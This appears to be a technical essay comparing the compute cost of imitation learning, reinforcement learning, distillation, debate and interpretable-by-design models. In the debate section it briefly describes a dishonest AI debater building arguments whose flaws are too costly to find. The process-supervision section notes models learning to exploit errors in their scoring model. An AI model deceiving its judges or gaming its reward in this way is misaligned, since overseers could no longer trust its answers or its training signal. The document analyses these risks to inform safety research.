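*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on recordings of the expert, then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each situation the learner got into with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these labels to its data, retrains and tries again. After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the learner's own mistakes produce.

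DAgger's shortfall is at most about uTε, where u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of one unit, the bound is 0.1, and if the loss is 10 units, it is 1. If a mistake can ruin the whole task, u is 1,000 and the bound is 100, the same as for behaviour cloning. Also, ε is the error rate in the expert's situations for behaviour cloning but in the learner's own for DAgger, where it could well be harder to keep low. The thousandfold gap between 100 and 0.1 is therefore between two worst cases, and it depends on ε being equal in both and on the expert recovering easily.

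People took the quadratic bound as a reason to expect overhead to grow with task length. The error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so keeping the shortfall fixed on a task 10 times as long would take 100 times as many demonstrations under the quadratic bound and 10 times as many under the linear one.

### A change of loss function and of analysis

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this growth can disappear. They analysed behaviour cloning with *logarithmic loss*, the loss used to train language models, applied to the expert's next action instead of the next token.

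Their simplest result has four conditions:

- The set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner can represent includes the expert's policy.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation.
- The reward for a whole run is at most R, however many steps the run has.
- A longer task does not require a larger set of policies. This is usually so if the learner uses the same parameters at every step.

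If the learner chooses among M policies and trains on N recorded runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ its shortfall is at most

8R · ln(2M/δ) / N.

The bound does not include T, the number of steps in the task. With R = 1, a logarithmic term equal to 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.08, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. The older analysis multiplies by T, so for 1,000 steps it would give a bound of about 10, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible reward is 1.

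The results differ because the proofs bound different quantities. The older analysis bounds the share of steps on which the learner is wrong, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors come at the start. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that a run contains any disagreement. Logarithmic loss suits this because the penalties for single steps add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions. Each recording then serves as one example of a complete run, and the chance of a disagreement in a new run falls as 1/N, regardless of the run's length. This chance is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. A run with a disagreement loses at most R.

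Only part of the improvement is due to the loss function. Foster and colleagues also proved that the older loss, which just counts wrong actions, gets the same rate if the learner can fit every recorded action exactly, so in that case the improvement came entirely from better analysis. If the fit is inexact, the factor of T can return with the older loss, while the bound for logarithmic loss still has no T in it. But the bound for logarithmic loss measures the remaining training error per run, and the bound for the older loss measures it per step. If training always leaves the same small error at each step, the error per run still grows with T.

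The 2010 theorem remains correct. It takes the error rate ε as given and does not determine how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach a given probability of completing a run without mistakes. The conclusion that behaviour cloning needs quadratically many demonstrations came from combining the theorem with a second bound. Each bound was tight on its own, but under these four conditions their worst cases do not occur together.

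When every step can earn a reward, R equals T and the new bound grows linearly, like DAgger's. Foster and colleagues proved that no method, interactive or not, can improve on linear growth for all sets of policies, even when the expert can recover from any mistake by losing one unit of reward. Under these conditions, the two methods have the same growth rate, although the gap between them had seemed to grow with T.

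They also tested the prediction, giving the imitator the same network architecture as the expert so that it could represent the expert's policy. As they lengthened runs from 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall stayed about the same for a simulated walking figure and shrank slightly in an Atari game. It grew in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. They attributed this growth to the expert's policy becoming more complex with length, so that the imitator needed a larger set of policies even though it used the same parameters at every step.

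### The gaps that remain

Removing a condition can bring back the dependence on length, whether or not interaction has an advantage. The table shows how the number of demonstrations or interactive runs must grow with T in the worst case.

| Situation | Recordings only | Interactive imitation |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | no growth | no growth |
| Reward at every step | T | T |
| Reward at every step, separate parameters for each step | T² | T, if mistakes are easy to undo |
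| Reward at every step, expert acts partly at random | T² | T² |
| Total reward limited, random errors corrupt the expert's actions | exponential | no growth, if the errors are rare and varied enough |

The old contrast still holds in the third row, but almost all practical systems share parameters across steps. The quadratic growth in the fourth row is real, and interaction doesn't remove it.

The last row comes from *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes a good expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, and the learner must match the expert without the noise. A recording of T steps has no errors with probability (1 − η)^T. At η = 1%, this is more than a third for 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. After the first error, a recording may show only situations that the clean expert would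 never have reached. An interactive learner avoids this by choosing the situations itself and asking the expert about each one, so a wrong answer at one step doesn't spoil the next.

Interaction alone was not enough in their experiments. They trained small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, using an expert that had a 20% chance of erring at each token and produced only noise after its first error. The models learned nothing from over a million interactions with either behaviour cloning or standard *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores them. Only Sriraman and colleagues' variant, in which the student always writes its most probable token, reached perfect accuracy.

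A learner may also be too small or too poorly informed to represent the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measured error as a squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences. If the best model the learner can represent has an error of 0.0001, training on next tokens can produce one with an error of the order of 0.1 on sequences of 1,000 tokens. Any method that adds up penalties token by token has this problem, including interactive ones. An ideal estimator would keep the error within a constant factor of the best, but nobody knows how to compute it with a practical amount of compute. For a simple class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to the ideal estimator, even though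 the data contain enough information, so the overhead moves into compute.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found a source of overhead that doesn't depend on length. Suppose a strong teacher model usually solves a problem by a leap that the student can't reproduce, and only one in 1,000 of its answers contains a solution the student could learn. A student that learns only from recordings of the teacher's answers may need on the order of 1,000 times as many of them, even if the whole answer counts as a single step. When the student could represent the teacher, they found no benefit from interaction in accuracy or speed in their experiments. This conflicts with the cases Sriraman and colleagues cite to motivate their noise model, in which on-policy distillation does better although the student and teacher share an architecture.

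A robot's errors can grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T when actions are continuous quantities such as forces, even in systems that look benign. For discrete tokens, the same paper puts the growth at polynomial or less. The simulated walker also had continuous actions, but its shortfall did not grow, so exponential growth is possible but should not be expected of every robot.

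*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) still cites the quadratic bound as the worst case when motivating interactive training for language-model agents. *Projected Distillation* (2026) analyzes a method that corrects a model's own attempts and derives a dependence on length that ranges from linear to quadratic, according to how much of each attempt the correction rewrites. The growth rate can differ for the same task, so a rate quoted for "imitation" is incomplete without the training method.

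### Counting bits

A different theoretical argument makes reinforcement learning look like the less efficient design. A reward that only records success or failure provides at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt, while a demonstration provides information at almost every token. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab used this argument in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) to explain why reinforcement learning worked as well when they trained a tiny add-on to a model as when they trained all of its parameters. Their explanation was that the rewards provided so little information that the add-on had room to store it.

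In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord used this argument to estimate how much information a model gets per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. Most tokens are fairly predictable to a model that has read a great deal, so Ord estimated about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right. That result carries at most one bit, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on tasks that take people an hour or more, Ord guessed a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token.

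Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. Ord summarised the reduction as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Even one bit per attempt is too high an estimate when the result is easy to predict. A model that succeeds 99% of the time gets about 0.08 bits from each attempt.

These are ceilings on what a model could learn, and Ord said that it may learn much less than the ceiling from either kind of training. Developers can also raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit. The most important reply, which Ord also made, is that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while many of the bits in a text concern the exact wording of something trivial.

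Suppose a model can already carry out 1,000 strategies for a problem and has to find the one that works, which takes about 10 bits of information. A single demonstration might identify the strategy, and if it is 10,000 tokens long, it also contains some 30,000 bits about phrasing. A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit, so the model needs at least 10 attempts, and about 500 on average if it has to try the strategies one by one. Learning from rewards therefore takes between 10 and 500 times as many samples, although a demonstration contains about 30,000 times as many bits as a reward. If no expert knows the strategy, no demonstration is available.

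The bit count also doesn't by itself imply a growing overhead. If reinforcement learning needed 30,000 times the compute at every level of performance, the overhead would be enormous but constant. It grows only if the information per token keeps falling, as it does when attempts get longer. During the training of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, answers lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length keeps rising in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A developer who holds the length fixed avoids this. The theory therefore doesn't determine the size or the growth of the overhead, and both have to be measured.

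### Limits on the cost of debate

Some theorems directly limit the overhead of a safety method. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who could not solve the problem alone. The early theory allowed the honest debater an exponential number of steps, which no real system could carry out. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras reduced this to a polynomial number in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023).

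Suppose a person could in principle settle a question by working through T small steps, but T is far too large for this to be practical. In a debate, the honest debater writes out the steps, the opponent points to one it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. When the steps involve no chance, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T·log T, and the judge makes a fixed number of judgements however large T is. The logarithm is about 20 for a million steps and about 30 for a billion, so the overhead grows very slowly.

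This overhead is relative to T, however, and the standard design may not need T steps. A model trained in the usual way might reach the same answer by pattern recognition, using a thousandth of the computation that a checkable argument would take. The theorem does not limit that ratio, which is the overhead a developer would face. It also assumes that the question breaks down into steps people can judge reliably, and that training produces debaters who play well. Where human judgements are partly random, the final answer must not be too sensitive to small changes in them.

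A dishonest debater can also exploit the way an argument is broken into steps, by building one whose flaw would take too much computation for anyone to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem with a protocol in which one system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

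The main assumption is stability, which means roughly that tiny errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not overturn the conclusion. A conclusion that needs 1,000 independent claims to be true fails this test. If each claim has a probability of 99.99%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but at 99.9% each it drops to about 37%. An estimator would have to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9% for every claim. Arguments supported by many separate lines of evidence are more stable. How many important questions have stable arguments, and how much work it takes to find them, are empirical matters.

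### Growth rates without constants

Even when all its assumptions hold, a theorem may give only a growth rate, without the constant factor. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, illustrates how much that constant matters. The standard fast method needs about n·log n operations for a signal of n points. Suppose a new method needs only about n·√(log n) operations, up to a constant factor.

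The standard method's overhead relative to the new one would then grow without limit as signals get longer. For a signal of a million points, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so with equal constants the new method would need 4.5 times fewer operations. If its constant were five times worse, it would be slower at that length. If its constant were 10 times worse, it would break even only when the logarithm reached 100, at a signal length of about 10³⁰ points, which is more than any computer will ever store.

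## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared by experiment

Experiments can measure the constants that theorems leave out. Since the first AlphaGo, researchers have compared imitation learning, the alternative design, with reinforcement learning (RL), the standard one, and the ranking has reversed. In games, RL far outperformed imitation. In language models, imitation has often reached the same score as RL with a tenth of the compute or less. The main reason for the reversal is probably that the game programs imitated people, while the language models imitate stronger models that have already been trained, usually with RL.

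### Programs that overtook their human examples

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used both imitation and reinforcement learning to build the first AlphaGo. When neither network could search ahead, the one trained further through self-play won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated human experts. But DeepMind kept the imitation network to suggest moves in the finished program because it worked better with the search. Perhaps this was because people consider a wider range of good moves.

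AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated it against its predecessors in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, using the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
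| AlphaGo Master | Zero's algorithm, plus human games and hand-made features | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | self-play only | 5,185 |

Most of the 1,446-point gap between Lee and Zero probably comes from differences in network design, not from Lee's reliance on human examples. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Master is a closer comparison, at 327 points below Zero, but it had also learned from self-play. None of the four programs in the table used imitation alone.

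A network of Zero's design, trained only to predict expert moves, played better than Zero at first. It stayed better at predicting human moves, but Zero was beating it within 24 hours. An experimenter who stopped after the first few hours would have picked the wrong method. Imitation seems to have a lower maximum playing strength, but the evidence comes from one network size and one collection of human games.

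Zero's own training also contained a kind of imitation, but the network imitated a search that kept getting stronger. In each position, the search looked ahead and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen by itself, and the network then learned to predict the search's choice.

AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, gives the clearest ranking. The Register (2019) reported how three versions ranked against people online. The version that had only imitated human players ranked in the top 16%, a version from midway through RL in the top 0.5%, and the final version in the top 0.15%. By those figures, about 100 times as many people ranked above the imitator as above the final version. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar was trained on data from both human games and games between agents, so the comparison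 shows what RL added to imitation, not what RL could do alone.

### Preference training and the size of the model

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations that people had written. It then asked people to rank the model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used those predictions as the reward for RL. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but the small model had received both kinds of training and the large one neither, so this result doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of imitation. For the largest model, OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days on imitation and 60 on RL, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6×10¹⁹ operations.) RL used about 12 times as much compute as imitation, and the two together used less than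 2% as much as the original training. InstructGPT's advantage also depended on the measure, since RL made the model worse on some standard tests of reading and translation until OpenAI mixed some ordinary text prediction back in.

In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported results from preference training on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse at a wide range of language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than without the training when given no worked examples, and about equally well when given some. Anyone who had extrapolated from the small models would have wrongly predicted that the training would make the large ones worse.

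### Copying a stronger model

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning (RL) to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek also tried two ways of teaching this skill to a model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of direct RL, the model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek instead used distillation, training the model on answers written by R1, it scored 72.6%. However, this comparison did not include the compute used to train R1.

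Such comparisons usually hold the size of the student model fixed, which favours long answers. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) had one teacher model answer the same questions with and without its reasoning written out, and trained students of five sizes on each version. At equal size, the students trained on the reasoning did better in 28 of 40 comparisons, but the reasoning made the texts 5 to 20 times longer. At equal training compute, a larger student trained on short answers usually did at least as well. On general multiple-choice questions, a short-answer student with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning student with 3 billion with a fifth of the compute. Reasoning caught up only on open-ended questions and in students of 7 billion parameters or more.

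On-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token, made the case for imitation look much stronger. Alibaba's Qwen3 team took a partly trained model and compared two ways of finishing its training. RL reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

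Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a replication on a model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary distillation on 400,000 problems brought the model's score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70%, using 9 to 30 times less compute than the researchers estimated ordinary distillation would have needed. They based that estimate on a trend line extended to two million problems, and judged that RL would have needed about as much compute as ordinary distillation.

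In a second experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up with its teacher in a seventh to a tenth of the training steps and with 50 to 100 times less compute. Thinking Machines attributes this to RL using most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while a student can copy the final strategy and skip the failed attempts.

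Distillation's advantage over RL can shrink or disappear with more training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, found that on-policy distillation improved their students quickly and then stalled, while RL improved them more slowly but for longer. By the end of training, RL was ahead on two of the three students, by about 1.5 points on average across ten mathematics tests, and level on the third. The best results came from combining the two methods, using rewards to choose which answers to reinforce and the teacher to determine which tokens in them mattered most. One student trained this way averaged 58.96, almost the same as its teacher's 58.98.

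A student model can also acquire its teacher's style without acquiring its knowledge. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated the imitators about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that the imitators had copied its confident style while closing little of the gap in factual accuracy, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. The later successes don't contradict this, because they mostly involve mathematics, with automatic checks on the answers, and students that already had much of the necessary knowledge.

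A model that improves at one skill may get worse at others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models either on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a Qwen model or with RL on mathematics problems. Imitation made Gemma, a Google model, worse at every kind of task outside mathematics. The student from the Qwen family lost much less, and it did better on a test of graduate-level science than the models trained with RL. RL also caused some forgetting. Measuring the overhead on mathematics alone would miss these effects.

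### Paying for the teacher

*RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough of its compute use to show how much depends on the teacher. The student models had 1.5 billion parameters and chose actions from a menu. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a student trained by RL alone needed 11 to 14 GPU-hours to complete 80% to 85% of the tasks. Students that first copied a teacher's successful runs needed 2.1 to 2.6 GPU-hours of RL and completed all the tasks. Copying alone had already brought these students to 99% or 100%, so RL had almost nothing left to improve.

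But the teacher itself had needed 8 hours of RL. The table adds the teacher's hours for this task and two others: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Countdown, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target.

| Task | Success with RL alone | Success with teacher | Hours, RL alone | Hours with teacher, student's RL only | Hours with teacher, including the teacher's RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
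| ALFWorld | 80–85% | 100% | 11.2–14.3 | 2.1–2.6 | 10.1–10.6 |
| Sokoban | 77% | 76% | 3.5–4 | 0.8–2.5 | 3.7–5.4 |
| Countdown | 58% | 70% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 8.4 |

Including the teacher's hours cuts the saving in ALFWorld from fivefold to between 5% and 30%, although the students still do better. In Sokoban, it eliminates the saving. In Countdown, using the teacher takes three times as long, though the extra 12 points could still make it worthwhile. These totals exclude the time spent collecting the teacher's runs and training on them, which was about 0.6 hours in ALFWorld.

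Most teachers serve more than one student. Suppose that training one model with RL costs R, and that distilling the result into another costs R/s. For n students, separate RL runs cost nR, while one teacher and n distillations cost R + nR/s, so

saving = n / (1 + n/s).

Thinking Machines measured s, the ratio of the compute needed for RL to the compute needed for distillation, at 50 to 100. At s = 50, training a teacher with RL and distilling it into one student takes 2% more compute than RL alone. Training one teacher and distilling it into 10 students takes 8.3 times less compute than training each student with RL, and with 100 students it takes 33 times less. Someone who already has the teacher, or can download it, saves the full factor of 50.

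The saving of 9 to 30 times needs a similar correction because it counts only the compute used to go from 60% to 70%, and both routes had already used a good deal to reach 60%. Including that first stage reduces the saving to between 3 and 5 times. Neither range includes the compute used to make the teacher.

Counting the compute used to train a large teacher can reverse the result. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Suppose that the Qwen team's teacher had taken the same 100,000 GPU-hours to train and had only one student. Distillation would then have taken 101,800 GPU-hours, and its compute multiplier relative to direct RL would be 5.7 instead of 0.1. With seven students, distillation would again take less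 compute than direct RL. If the teacher's pretraining were also counted and there were only one student, the multiplier would be about 150. The multiplier for the same student on the same test can therefore vary by a factor of 1,500, depending on how much of the teacher's training is counted.

The right one of these multipliers to use depends on the decision. A company that wants a cheap small model can ignore what others have already spent. But someone who proposes imitation as a way to avoid RL, perhaps because rewards could teach a system to pursue goals nobody intended, has to count the teacher's training. If everyone gave up RL, there would be no RL-trained teachers, and people would have to provide the demonstrations, as they did for the first game programs.

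### Rewarding the steps or the result

Developers can reward a model for each step of its reasoning, called *process supervision*, or only for its final answer, called *outcome supervision*. Process supervision looked safer because it trains a model to reason in ways that people have approved. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI argued that it was also more effective, and so had a negative alignment tax. They paid people to label about 800,000 reasoning steps as good or bad and trained a model to predict the labels. They then used this model to choose among many candidate answers to each problem in a set of mathematics problems. It chose a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final results.

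The experiment tested how well the two models selected answers, but did not use them as rewards to train the model that wrote the answers. Outcome supervision also avoids the expense of the labels, because a program can check a final answer.

DeepSeek tried step rewards for R1 and decided against them. In 2025 it gave three reasons: general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a model in training learns to exploit the errors of the model that scores it, so the scoring model then needs retraining. DeepSeek still found such a scoring model useful for ranking finished answers, as OpenAI had used it in its tests, but thought that in large-scale RL the benefits did not justify the extra compute. At least for DeepSeek's use in large-scale RL, the tax had gone from negative to positive.

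Newer methods have since brought back detailed feedback in a different form. They score every token, so the reasoning doesn't have to be divided into steps, and they do this without paying people for labels. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chip maker Nvidia's largest model, learned from more than ten specialised teacher models, which scored every token of Nemotron's own attempts.

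A model can also be its own teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt a programming problem, showed it the resulting error messages, and then had it score its original attempt again. Training on these scores matched the final accuracy of ordinary RL with a quarter as many attempts, and ended at 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for ordinary RL. The method needs no outside teacher, so it doesn't have the hidden compute that distillation from another model does.

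Even here, which method scored higher sometimes depended on training time. On biology questions, where the only feedback was whether an answer was correct, a Qwen model scored 50.6% after an hour of self-distillation and 35.1% after an hour of ordinary RL. After five hours, it scored 56.8% with self-distillation and 59.9% with ordinary RL.

These results support the claim that detailed feedback reduces the compute needed for training. They are much weaker evidence for the safety benefit that made process supervision attractive, because the score now measures agreement with a model. Thinking Machines give an example in which a student model calculates how many ice cubes are in a frying pan without accounting for melting. The teacher penalises the phrases that start the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them. This feedback helps the student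 learn, but it doesn't require any person to have read or approved the reasoning.

### A ceiling and a speed

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which RL methods merely learn slowly and which have a lower ceiling. For each variant, they measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, its pass rate R, as training compute C increased. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

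R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and Khatri and colleagues treat it as the measure of efficiency. They preferred this curve to the power law usually used for pretraining because a pass rate can't exceed 100% and the fits were more stable.

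On this curve, too, a lower ceiling can look like a small compute overhead at first. Suppose two methods both start at 25%, with B = 1 and the same C_mid, but have ceilings of 61% and 52%. The second method needs 1.5 times as much compute as the first to reach a pass rate of 34%, 2 times as much to reach 43%, 5.5 times as much to reach 50% and 19 times as much to reach 51.5%. It cannot reach 53% with any amount of compute.

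Khatri and colleagues found those two ceilings before and after a change in numerical precision. In their setup, some processors generate answers and others update the model, and the two groups calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, a mismatch to which RL is sensitive. When they calculated the network's last layer with more digits in both groups, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of their final recipe suggested an error margin of only 0.02. Before the change, researchers could easily have mistaken the lower ceiling for a limit of RL itself. If an imitation method beats an RL baseline with this fault, rounding errors may explain part of its lead.

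The benefit of the extra precision also depended on the other design choices. The team combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. Removing the extra precision now made little difference in the model with 8 billion parameters, though it still mattered in a larger model. Most of the other choices also barely changed the performance ceiling and mainly affected efficiency. An improvement that helps a weak baseline therefore can't be assumed to help a strong one as much.

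Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Smaller batches (fewer problems per update) gave faster progress early on, but larger batches reached a higher performance ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but gave better results later. Testing every variant at full scale would take far too much compute, so Khatri and colleagues proposed choosing between them by their fitted curves. To check this, they fitted the curve for ScaleRL to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued the run to 100,000, where the results were close to the prediction.

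Cheng and colleagues tested such predictions on a wider range of tasks in October 2026. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two RL runs and continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Over that range, the predictions were reliable in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had made their main predictions for problems like those in the training data, which is probably the easier case.

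Cheng and colleagues also fitted a straight line, which has no ceiling, against the logarithm of compute. Within the fitted range, the line and the sigmoid were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond that range, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line than to the sigmoid, while the run that included coding levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

In the example with a ceiling of 61%, a straight line that touches the sigmoid at its midpoint differs from it by only a quarter of a percentage point at twice the midpoint's compute. The gap grows to 6 points at 10 times that compute and 24 points at 100 times. Khatri and colleagues' longest extrapolation was just under a factor of three, for a larger model. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

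## The measured cost of interpretable models

An *interpretable-by-design model* lets people follow its internal steps, so it needs no separate explanation after training. People held firm views about how much accuracy such models lose long before anyone had measured it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its explainable AI programme with a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rose. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes, and called the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth.

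### Where simple models match complex ones

Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables whose columns have a natural meaning, like a person's age. She wrote that simple methods often do about as well as deep neural networks on such data once someone has prepared the columns well. These methods include logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each column, and decision lists, which are short chains of if-then rules.

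One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin reported that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate. The short list also leaves less room for typing errors. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms contain at least one error, compared with 2% of two-entry forms.

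Rudin also helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data, and its most accurate models ended up being simple. A benchmark with fixed data would not have measured this benefit, which can make the overhead of an interpretable model negative.

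One explanation for such results is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call the models within a small tolerance of the best one the *Rashomon set*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) recounts later studies that found these sets to be large and varied in practice. A large set is more likely to include a simple model, though it isn't guaranteed to. Noise is probably another reason. If chance decides much of who gets arrested again, even the best model soon reaches a limit, and a simple model can reach it too. This limit corresponds to the floor E in scaling laws.

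Nobody has found a short list of rules that predicts text well. A language model's training loss keeps falling as developers add compute, and a token means little apart from its context. Rudin thought designers could build some forms of interpretability into image recognition without losing accuracy, but her comparisons of simple and complex models used tabular data, so developers can't use them to estimate how competitive an interpretable language model would be.

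### Softmax linear units

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so people can't understand the network by labelling its neurons. In 2022, Anthropic tried to change this with a new activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. A *softmax linear unit* multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax, a formula that gives large inputs most of the total. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first outputs about 3.5 and the others about 0.04 each. This encourages training to represent a concept with one strong neuron instead of many weak ones.

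*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that more of the neurons in Anthropic's design came to respond to a single concept, and that the model predicted text as well as before. But a signal reduced to 0.04 is still present, and the design rescaled the outputs afterwards, which can make a faint signal strong again. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) notes that lower activity can hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them, as Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged. The cost was low, but perhaps only because the network could still store information in places nobody examined.

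### An autoencoder inside GPT-4

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on the internal signals of a finished model. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few *features* from a very large set, and researchers hope people can understand what each feature means. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. They then replaced GPT-4's signal with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it. The training loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

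The same autoencoder scored a nearly perfect 98.2% on an older measure. That measure compares using the reconstruction to replacing the signal with zeros, which wrecks the model. Suppose zeros raise the training loss from 2 to 12. A reconstruction that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves the loss at 2.18, which is 9% too high. With an exponent of 0.06 and no floor, a 9% gap in loss corresponds to about a fourfold difference in compute.

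Gao and colleagues got the 10% figure by replacing the signal at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, on texts of only 64 tokens. Replacing every layer would probably have done more damage, while a larger autoencoder would have done less. Nobody proposed deploying the resulting model. The figure measures how much of GPT-4's ability the features failed to capture when used to explain a standard model, not how much ability a model built to be interpretable would lack. The loss may also grow with scale, because for a fixed number of active features, larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew.

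### Weight-sparse transformers

Leo Gao, who led the autoencoder work, later led a team at OpenAI that designed models to be interpretable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with nearly all their weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to trace.

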